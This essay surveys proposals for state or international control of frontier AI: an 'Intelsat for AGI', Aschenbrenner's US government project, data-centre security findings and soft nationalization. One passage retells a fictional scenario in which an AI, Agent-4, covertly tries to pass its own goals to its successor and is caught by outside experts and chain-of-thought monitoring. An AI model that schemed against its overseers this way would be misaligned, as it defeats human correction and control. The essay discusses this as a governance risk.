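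In August 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to work with other nations. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. COMSAT managed the satellite system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which was first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1 percent and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement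 fell to 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could not block it indefinitely. In exchange for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 percent.

Intelsat partly weakens the objection that governments negotiate too slowly for AI, because it shows that a few allies can sign an interim deal in two years if they postpone their hardest disagreements. However, the Europeans agreed quickly partly because they had considered a rival system and realized that they lacked the technology to build one. Today, the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that partners with more bargaining power may hold out for a better deal. Governments are also less willing to share AGI because it has much greater military uses than a telephone satellite.

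### Forethought's case for and against a joint project

MacAskill turned the precedent into a full design, which Forethought published in January 2026. He compares a coalition of democracies, including the United States, with three alternatives. A purely American project would give one government more power, making it easier for that government to become a dictatorship. Allies would also contribute money, chips and researchers, which could lengthen the project's lead and give it time to pause during an intelligence explosion. But a committee of governments might be slow enough to fall behind competitors, or run the project badly enough to lose control of the AI.

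A joint project is more likely than regulated private companies to gain a monopoly, and therefore to end the race among developers. It also concentrates power and may reduce innovation. Another Forethought paper, on whether the West should have one project or several, reached a more sceptical conclusion about centralization. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than one led by a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, but MacAskill considers it less feasible and fears that the Security Council would paralyse it.

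His preference for democracies comes from an unusual concern that the board of the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he wrote with Hadshar, considers how this could happen if the project reached superintelligence too quickly for anyone to resist it. MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer several elected governments to control the board, rather than one government or a chief executive, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would fix each country's voting weight in advance so that no country could gain votes by creating digital citizens.

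MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that including every country would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This argument may justify excluding billions of people when the goal is moral diversity, which is their concern, but it won't persuade an Indian or a Brazilian that the board has a right to govern them. MacAskill and Hadshar call their conclusions weakly held and say that other considerations could outweigh them.

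### Members, rules and the draft treaty

The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries and very large companies could join later by buying shares. MacAskill would invite China to buy shares but presumes that the United States would reject it as a founder. Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, would not get a founder's vote. MacAskill leaves it off the founders' list to make Chinese participation more likely, though it could invest as "Chinese Taipei".

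Countries that stay out can still be "in good standing" if they don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. China would therefore gain something by tolerating the project, but it would have to rely on a promise from a rival trying to build superintelligence. MacAskill concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

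The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build models, which it would own. Its training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and it would eventually build superintelligence. Bostrom warned about this acceleration in 2014. MacAskill would accept earlier AGI if its developers gained more control over when to stop and start. He expects most safety work to happen after AI systems can do research themselves, so he cares more about having time then than now.

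Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill says he thinks the greatest danger comes from an intelligence explosion, which automated AI research could start. He therefore argues that the project should monopolize that ability, along with other potentially catastrophic capabilities such as engineering pathogens. Companies could still build large models for forecasting, negotiation or education, and governments could subsidize them.

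Very few companies can afford training runs of this size, so MacAskill thinks inspectors could audit each run at intervals or even work inside the company. Offenders could go to prison or lose the right to train models. A reader of the note objected that it would be hard to define clearly which AI counts as doing AI research. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without listing every possible fraud. The comparison helps with deliberate cheating, but a model trained to write ordinary software might become good at AI research without anyone intending it. MacAskill acknowledges the related risk that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things.

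Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement while America's technological advantage was shrinking. But if AGI increased the advantage of whoever controlled the project, the other members would have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first.

### Who could pass or block a decision

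The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares, except that companies and individuals would have no vote. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

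Suppose every share carries a vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the countries other than the United States, which together have 48 percent, can neither pass nor block one. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote, and the nine founders together have 67 percent. If no other country supports them, a proposal fails if a founder with even half a percent defects. The non-founders together have 33 percent, just too little to block a major decision, so China and its friends would always need help from a founder. The United States can block any major decision alone. Any four other founders can too, however few shares they own, because only five founders would be left in favour.

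The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes only if every share carried a vote. Shares bought by companies are not counted, so each purchase raises every country's voting weight. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 percent would carry votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of the countries holding those shares would not be members. The table shows the possibilities, calculated from the design's figures.

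| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | All nine founders | Does the US have two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All except the 23% on sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The last two rows apply if companies buy all the shares for sale. They probably also apply on the project's first day, before anyone has bought those shares, unless the treaty counts unsold shares in the total. In either case, the United States would have two thirds of the votes, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it. The draft treaty omits that requirement so, read literally, it would sometimes let the United States choose the AI's goals, exclude new members and amend the treaty without any ally's support.

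MacAskill almost certainly did not intend this, because he wants to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. Putting the six-founder rule into the treaty would fix the problem. Copying Intelsat's rule more closely would also fix it, because requiring the American votes plus a fixed percentage works however large the American share becomes.

### Holding the United States to the agreement

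The voting rules would help only as long as the United States obeyed them. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and a president could send troops to the data centres. MacAskill's first safeguard against this is the founders' kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. Splitting protects a stored copy better than a running one, because computers normally need usable weights to run a model. MacAskill also suspects that the United States would refuse the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own, so the United States would keep the chips it owned.

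Sharing control may also make theft easier. One reader of Forethought's Intelsat paper thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep a multinational project's technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that full technical access could be limited to a few founders, perhaps only the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence. That would reduce the number of possible leaks, but it would also leave fewer countries able to check what the Americans are doing.

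MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to accept any limits. Allies would share the costs and secure its chip supply, and some researchers who dislike working for one government might join an international project. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, or start an "Airbus for AGI". He thinks these threats need not be very credible because the allies would be asking for so little. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is built around the same bargain. Other countries get influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States runs the project day to day. Critics who worry most about American power will find this too large a concession, since Washington is more likely to accept the design the less it constrains Washington.

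The series also contains a plan in case an intelligence explosion begins with no treaty in place. When AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft the necessary agreements. By comparison, Intelsat's founders needed two years to reach an interim agreement on satellites. Forethought is also unsure whether the plan's enforcement would work. Proposals to ban superintelligence by treaty call for governments to agree much earlier.

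MacAskill tentatively considers an international AGI project desirable and feasible, but expects many of his specifics to be wrong. In the newsletter version, he adds that he has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either would make a monopoly less valuable, because developers would have less need of the extra time it would give them. He has no current plans to continue this research, and Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists no later title about an international project up to June 2026. He is more confident that somebody should work out the best version of such a project in advance, in case a sudden change in political opinion makes governments want one quickly.

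## June 2024: a US government project that spends its lead on safety

MacAskill's design can't begin until several governments have signed a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to act sooner and gather allies around its own project. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking information. On 4 June 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. One of them, *The Project*, introduced a much wider audience to the idea of a US government programme to build AGI.

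Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028, and he argues that it should. He calls the prediction his main claim. The two claims need different evidence, and he admits that a project he considers inevitable may not be a good one.

### Why he expected a project

Aschenbrenner began his argument by extrapolating the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. He expected AI agents to start automating software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028. Many millions of them would then do AI research, starting an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and producing superintelligence by 2030. Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny. If AGI takes much longer, the case for a project loses its urgency, because Aschenbrenner accepts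 that regulation may then be appropriate.

He then argues that superintelligence would decide wars. In another essay from the series, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares it to the technology that won the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive. He thinks it might even neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

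Shulman and Armstrong had raised the same possibility in 2011. The Gulf War is only partial evidence for it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had already built its equipment and trained people to use it. A state that had just developed superintelligence would still have to turn designs into working weapons. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown obstacles could slow this down, but doubts that they would save an army without superintelligence for more than a few years.

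If Aschenbrenner is right, every major intelligence service will want to steal or sabotage the leading company's work. He thinks no start-up can withstand that. A knowledgeable employee could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long phone call, and a spy could copy the weights. Securing both would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and armed protection of data centres, much of which only a government can provide. He says security alone is, in some sense, enough to make the government project necessary.

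He expects officials to notice all this late and then act very quickly. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American leaders went within weeks from dismissing Covid to closing the country and spending more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. For AI, the shock might be a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading company. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that by May 2026 the companies had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions, though the deadline was still ahead.

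### Contractors under state command

Aschenbrenner had in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he didn't rule out the army employing AI researchers directly. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government might set up a joint venture. The developers would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), in about the same sense that AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power.

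This arrangement falls between a public–private consortium and a national project. Shareholders might keep their companies, but the state would direct the work. Aschenbrenner points out that the government lets private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but never lets them possess a complete one, so his project would be unusually private by that standard. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could sell civilian versions of the technology, much as Boeing used what it learned building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

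He trusts the state with this power because its restraints have held for centuries. The US armed forces could already overthrow the government if they wanted to, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He would also involve Congress and have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

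This is the weakest part of his case. The old restraints work largely because a president needs thousands of people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse. Aschenbrenner writes that a dictator with superintelligence could have a perfectly obedient robot army, and that a company's chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would already have replaced most of them. He doesn't explain why a president would be different. The project could train its systems to refuse illegal orders, but somebody would have to decide how, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked on checks and balances for such a project.

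### How a lead could pay for safety

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety matters even to people who don't share his views on China. He thinks reaching superintelligence safely may require a delay of perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devoting a large share of computing power to alignment research. He considers a treaty that would give everyone this time "fanciful", because a state that secretly broke it could win within months, so the time would have to come from a lead over rivals. He says a two-year lead would leave room for caution, which a two-month lead would not.

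A developer can stop only for as long as its lead over the nearest rival that keeps going. Suppose the leading American developer needs 6 months for safety work and is 12 months ahead of China and 2 months ahead of a second American company. If Chinese spies steal the leader's weights, its lead over China falls to 3 months, the time China needs to get the model running and build on it. The table shows what happens if the leader stops for the full 6 months and nobody else does.

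| Situation | Nearest rival that keeps going | Usable lead | Leader's position after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race, weights secure | The second American company | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| Companies race, weights stolen | The second American company | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| Companies merged, weights stolen | China | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| Companies merged, weights secure | China | 12 months | 6 months ahead |

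Only the last arrangement leaves enough time. Better security achieves nothing while the second company is free to overtake the first, and a merger achieves little if China can copy the model. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to solve both problems. He adds that a careful company's precautions are wasted if its weights are stolen, because everyone's safety then depends on how careful the thieves are.

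The pause also makes theft more damaging. While a developer is improving its models quickly, stolen weights soon go out of date. During a six-month pause, no newer model replaces its best one, and spies have the whole six months to steal it. Shifting computing power to alignment instead of pausing also sets a project back. If progress is proportional to computing power, a project that gives half of its chips to alignment for a year falls behind by the same six months.

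When a developer uses its lead also matters. If it pauses too early, its researchers have only weak systems to study and little help from AI in studying them, but if it waits too long, the system may already be able to mislead its testers. Aschenbrenner wants the state involved a couple of years before the intelligence explosion so that it can improve security and build a working organization, but he would save most of the lead for the explosion.

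The example shows that companies need to stop together, but not that the state should own or command them. A law that made every American company pause at the same point would also produce the last row of the table, if the weights were secure. But Aschenbrenner argues that regulators are too slow. He expects the situation in an intelligence explosion to change every week and the evidence about safety to be ambiguous, so he thinks managing it would be more like fighting a war than enforcing a standard.

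### What it would take to secure the lead

Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI, spent a year investigating how the government could set up such a project. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. It concludes that the United States would have no lead until it secured its AI companies. China can spy on those companies and American agencies generally can't, so a breakthrough in California might help the Chinese military before it helped the American military.

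In November 2024, Harris and Harris inspected a large data centre with former special forces operators. One operator said an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. In the worked example, a six-month outage would cut the 12-month lead to the six months the safety work needs, and a year's outage would eliminate it. Harris and Harris estimated that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

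They also found that sabotage makes theft easier. If an attack closes a well-protected data centre, the project has to stop or move its work to a less secure one, where the weights may be easier for spies to steal. A project in a race therefore has to protect its data centres from sabotage to keep its weights secure.

Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that an enemy could use for sabotage. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when the server is off. Anyone who gains control of one has privileged access to the server. Several teams had tentatively concluded that they could not bring existing data centres up to the necessary standard, so the project would need new ones, preferably far from cities.

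This undermines Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will act late but still in time, because alarm in Congress doesn't speed up construction or the delivery of electrical transformers. If the project needed seven months to move into secure buildings and couldn't safely train anything more capable until then, its 12-month lead would shrink to five months before the safety work started. This is why Harris and Harris want to start building now, whether or not the government launches a full project.

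They don't think defence would be enough, so they propose slowing China's progress through offensive operations and securing American research before pushing towards superintelligence. They concede that this could escalate, but argue that any company close to superintelligence would provoke sabotage anyway. That argument is reasonable about the eventual risk but less convincing about timing, because American attacks on Chinese laboratories would give Beijing a reason to retaliate long before anyone was close to superintelligence.

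Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, could run the project. Most of the specialists they consulted, however, doubted that the government could manage frontier AI day to day. They would limit its role to supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The government would also struggle to pay for everything, since large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Private investors would therefore keep funding more capable models in return for profits, while the government paid for security, control research and oversight. Investors who earn money only when the project sells something would have reason to oppose a six-month pause.

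Much of this evidence is hard to check because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published version blacks out the details of the cheapest attacks. The study is most useful as a list of what a government would have to get right. It gives outsiders little basis for estimating how likely each attack is to work.

### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, presents the choice between racing and slowing down as a story with two endings. Its fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and eventually builds a system, Agent-4, that its staff have reason to distrust.

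In the slowdown ending, an oversight committee votes to slow the work. According to a summary by the Chinese-language blog yfgit2012 (2025), OpenBrain then limits the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. It also brings in outside experts, who discover that Agent-4 has been trying to give the next generation of AI its own goals. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent replacements, which may be less capable. Meanwhile, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to transfer data centres and computing power from weaker American companies to OpenBrain to keep it ahead of its Chinese rival.

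This is close to what Aschenbrenner proposed. The leader gives up some speed, and the state makes up for it by taking computing power from the leader's domestic competitors. The replacements also use designs that preserve the chain of thought, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) explains. People can read this written reasoning, which an AI produces before it answers, and notice misaligned goals as they appear. A developer who pauses without a way to find out what is wrong may simply lose a few months.

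The story ends well partly because its writers have the committee vote the right way and the investigators find the problem in time, so it isn't evidence of how often the strategy would work. Even the good ending has a serious flaw, because the superintelligence is aligned with a small committee of company leaders and government officials. In introducing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the same team, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* presents what the team thinks should happen instead. It relies on a verified deal between the United States and China, with superintelligence arriving in 2040.

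### Whether there would be enough lead, and who would spend it

The strategy fails if the safety work takes longer than the lead, and nobody knows how long the work will take. Aschenbrenner's essay offers six months as an illustration, without a calculation. If the work were equally likely to take any length of time up to two years, a 12-month lead would be enough half the time, and a 3-month lead one time in eight. Those odds are poor for a project that could cause a catastrophe, though they may still be better than those of a company with no lead.

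Harris and Harris found that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 percent. They based this on conversations with only 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies. A few months of extra work might remove much of the danger if the lower figures are right, but at the higher ones researchers may need a conceptual breakthrough, which can't be scheduled. Harris and Harris accept this, and want the project to develop narrower tools that would keep the United States ahead and to preserve the option of not building superintelligence at all.

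Even a sufficient lead doesn't make the project safer if the people in charge refuse to spend it, and they wouldn't know exactly how large it was. If intelligence agencies estimated that China was between 3 and 12 months behind, an official afraid of losing would plan for 3 and conclude that a 6-month pause would let China pull ahead. Aschenbrenner describes almost this situation, in which alignment tests look ambiguous and a three-month delay seems wise, but then a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. He is not confident that a government project would choose well.

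The arguments for starting the project also conflict with the arguments for stopping it. To get trillions of dollars from Congress, supporters would have to persuade politicians that a few months could decide who dominates the world. A politician who believed this would struggle to give up six of those months. Aschenbrenner needs leaders who fear China enough to build the project and also fear the AI enough to delay it. Such leaders may exist, but he doesn't show that the process he predicts would select them.

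He replies that private companies are worse. They have the usual commercial incentives, and less careful competitors would put pressure on even a careful company. A single government could at least decide for everybody. Harris and Harris offer a more practical answer: require several leaders, responsible for strategy, security and control, to approve each dangerous training run. An official in charge of AI control would report directly to the head of the project, and researchers could warn the leadership without going through company executives. Their plan would also set the conditions for a halt in advance. These rules would make a pause more likely, but a president who thought the country was losing a war could override most of them.

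### More money, more rivals

Before Aschenbrenner's essay, people in the effective altruism movement had already argued over whether nationalization would make AI safer. One proposal was for the US government to ban private companies from building AGI and hire their researchers into a new agency. Like Bostrom, its supporters thought that a merged developer would have less reason to hurry and could spend more on alignment. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, had a similar idea. He wondered aloud whether the United States should merge OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon, since it had run one Manhattan Project rather than three.

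Opponents answered that nationalization might speed up the technology that people wanted to make safe, because a government has far more money than a company. At the time, the US government spent about 30 times as much each year as Google's parent, Alphabet. Those who raised this objection expected it to weaken as companies grew, and it has lost some force. The $300 billion in the Gladstone study is already more than the government could easily replace.

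A project could still accelerate AI without new money by pooling existing chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that consolidation alone would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The benefit would depend almost entirely on how China responded. If China's schedule stayed the same, the 12-month American lead discussed above would grow to 24 months, enough for a long pause. If China pooled its own chips in response and also gained a year, the lead would still be 12 months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage a year earlier.

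The effective altruists disagreed about that response. Supporters of an agency hoped the government could present it as a project for all humanity, invite researchers from every country and promise publicly what it would and wouldn't do with AGI. They saw no reason for anyone to attack it. Opponents pointed out that Washington's most prominent message about AI was that America must stay ahead of China. They also thought rival states might secretly sabotage each other's work, as the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The risk of preemption later became one of the main objections to a national project.

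Secrecy won't solve the problem, because China would know about the project from the start. The specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed agreed that its enormous energy use would reveal it. Aschenbrenner would try to calm rivals with an offer once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept limits on their own AI. But rivals would have no deal during the most dangerous period, when Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first.

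Critics in the earlier debate also objected that the government knew and cared less about catastrophic AI risk than the leading companies did. Supporters replied that officials were ignorant rather than indifferent, and that the companies' former employees would bring their concerns to an agency they staffed. But those employees would have less freedom to act on their concerns. A researcher who thinks a company is reckless can resign and join a competitor. Aschenbrenner's project would have no domestic competitor, and he expects the security services to restrict researchers' freedom to leave.

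Some of the measures that protect a lead don't require a national project. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends measures to extend the US lead, better cybersecurity, and research on how to verify what other countries are doing. It also discusses a "paced" form of automated AI research, which could direct work towards safety while still improving capabilities much faster than today. A government could do all this while companies went on competing. But it would still need a way to make them stop together when a pause mattered most, and Aschenbrenner doubts that anything short of a chain of command could do that in time.

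## 2024: gradual state control without ownership

Later in 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis responded to Aschenbrenner. They agreed that the US government would take control of frontier AI, but doubted that it would do so through a single project. They expected it to gradually increase its control over private companies instead, which they called soft nationalization.

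Their paper is a forecast, and Cheng and Katzke state that they neither advocate a national security approach to AI nor recommend any of the policies they list. They wanted people working on AI safety to plan for what the government would probably do, even where that was unwelcome. For example, they predicted that the United States would not slow frontier development unless rivals such as China joined an agreement.

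### Why a single project seemed unlikely

Cheng and Katzke start with the size of the frontier AI industry, which already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which made most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Shareholders would fight a seizure of only the AI laboratories almost as hard as a seizure of the whole companies, because these companies had built their long-term plans around the laboratories.

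American politicians also tend to believe that private competition put the country ahead in AI. Merging the companies would remove competitors and reduce the variety of approaches, so a president who wanted to stay ahead of China might see a merger as a risk. Finally, controls narrower than ownership may be enough if the government mainly wants to keep China from getting AI, use AI in cyber operations, and prevent biological weapons.

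One reader objected that the paper treated AI like a normal technology, and that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials might need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try milder measures in the meantime. Whether the state went further would depend partly on whether those measures worked. Aschenbrenner forecast an intelligence explosion in four or five years. Even on that schedule, officials would have time to try milder measures, but perhaps not enough to find out that they had failed.

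### What each lever gives the state

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers, covering management, operations, security and finance. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to nearly full control. The table summarizes the main sets.

| Lever | Milder use | Stronger use | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Companies report break-ins and follow set practices | Government teams test defences, and sites get protection like that of nuclear plants | Model weights that are harder to steal |
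| Personnel vetting | Key researchers need security clearances | Researchers face travel limits or must work for the state | Fewer leaks, and a say in who does the work |
| Licensing | Companies report large training runs | Companies need approval to train or release a model | Power to delay or stop a model |
| Compute controls | Companies register chips and large data centres | The state caps, allocates or owns computing power | Knowledge of who can train what, and power to limit it |
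| Procurement | Agencies buy single products | Companies and agencies build military models together | Models that suit its needs, and influence over companies that want its money |
| Board seats | Officials advise the company | Government directors vote, or control the board | Inside information and a vote on strategy |
| Equity | The state buys 10 to 25 percent | It takes a majority, or buys the whole company | Votes and a share of the profits |

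Some governments have kept a "golden share" in companies they privatized, a small stake that lets them veto major decisions. The US government took a majority of General Motors in 2009, and by April 2026 it was the largest shareholder of the chip maker Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). When politicians discussed public stakes in AI companies that June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned of "corporate-government fusion" (Fortune, 2026).

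Many of these levers let the government see or use a model but not stop it. Others do let the government stop a model, including licensing, strong compute controls, and a requirement that a federal agency be able to switch off a running system. A reader pointed out that contracts and monitoring are ordinary in most industries, and that calling them nationalization might turn people against oversight they would otherwise accept. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label fits the mildest levers poorly.

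### The Defense Production Act

The government could use the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for several levers. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has extended it many times. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president put defence orders first and allocate scarce goods, Title III supports new production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. President Biden used Title VII to make AI companies report on training and safety tests, under an order that the government later rescinded.

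The original Act also let the state requisition property, but that power lapsed on 30 June 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A president who wanted the state to own an AI company would therefore need another legal authority.

Title I is still powerful. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined it after the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. The government can certainly require a company to fill government orders first for a product it already sells. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president considers necessary. It rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the allocation power since. The transfer of computing power in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would therefore test a largely unused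 part of the law.

It is less clear whether the state could make a company change its model. If a contract forbids certain uses, the government could argue that the model without those restrictions is the same product on different terms. Requiring the company to retrain the model to remove its refusals looks more like ordering a new product. By default, the regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein also notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous laws.

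Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get supplies to the armed forces, which makes it an awkward tool for slowing AI down. A president might try to use the Act's allocation power to deny chips to a reckless company, but would probably face a lawsuit. But the limits on the Act's purpose are looser than its origins suggest. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the law became a general economic tool. Also in 2026, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that the Trump administration planned to use the Act's funding to lower fuel prices.

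### How the levers combine

Cheng and Katzke illustrate their forecast with three scenarios. In the middle one, set in late 2029, American intelligence agencies learn that China is developing drone swarms that can fight without human intervention. The news leaks, and officials fear that China will become bolder towards Taiwan. The United States has mostly funded exploratory research and left the companies alone, so it has no comparable weapons.

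In response, the government pays for a large development partnership to catch up in weapons, and requires the companies to commit substantial resources to military AI. To prevent leaks, it requires key researchers to get security clearances and restricts sharing research with non-allied countries. It puts its own directors on company boards to make sure the companies' work serves defence. Because smugglers have been getting chips to China, it also requires permits to own or use the newest chips. Shareholders still own the companies, but the state now influences what they build, whom they employ and with whom they share research.

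None of these measures checks whether the new systems are aligned. The partnership probably makes the problem worse, because it speeds up military AI without requiring anyone to look for hidden goals. This follows from the forecast. If officials pull levers in response to their fears, and they fear China more than loss of control, they will mostly pull the levers that help against China.

In the 2035 scenario, a biotech start-up's model makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys all the shares and moves the staff into a national agency. It also bans similar research elsewhere, because officials now see the technology itself as the danger. This is the only full takeover in the three scenarios, and the company is small enough for the state to buy.

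### Control without a formal decision

Seth Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argued that the government might not need formal powers to gain control of AGI. He imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company. They say that their bosses would like to follow its progress towards AGI, that none of this is official, and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. They might also mention the laws on exporting military technology. A company would have little to gain by refusing, and the officials could ask for more as AGI came closer.

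Herd's main premise is that governments want control of anything that could change the balance of power. AGI could invent weapons faster than people can, so he expects security officials to see its importance before most politicians do. He thinks governments will probably pursue AGI and try to keep others from having it, whether or not they formally nationalize any company. He is less sure that they will act soon enough to stop it from spreading.

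According to Herd's account of the precedents, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed to control cryptography. AI resembles nuclear technology as long as training requires huge data centres, but it resembles cryptography once someone has copied the weights. Herd says he is no expert in law or government, and he relied partly on chatbots to identify which laws would apply, so his legal claims are weaker evidence than his argument about what officials will want.

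Herd leaves open whether government control would be good. Fewer developers would mean fewer chances for somebody to build a misaligned AGI or use AGI to seize power, and governments are usually more patient than companies. But control could also put AGI in dangerous hands and turn a commercial race into one between states with a history of distrusting each other. Herd wants people to work out which effect is larger before urging governments to hurry.

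### People who recommend oversight without takeover

Cheng, Katzke and Herd all expect more state control, but none of them endorses it. The Cairo Review describes soft nationalization as "already underway" and argues that private ownership under heavy state supervision suits the American system better than a takeover would. That claim is mainly about what is likely, and doesn't show that the arrangement is safe.

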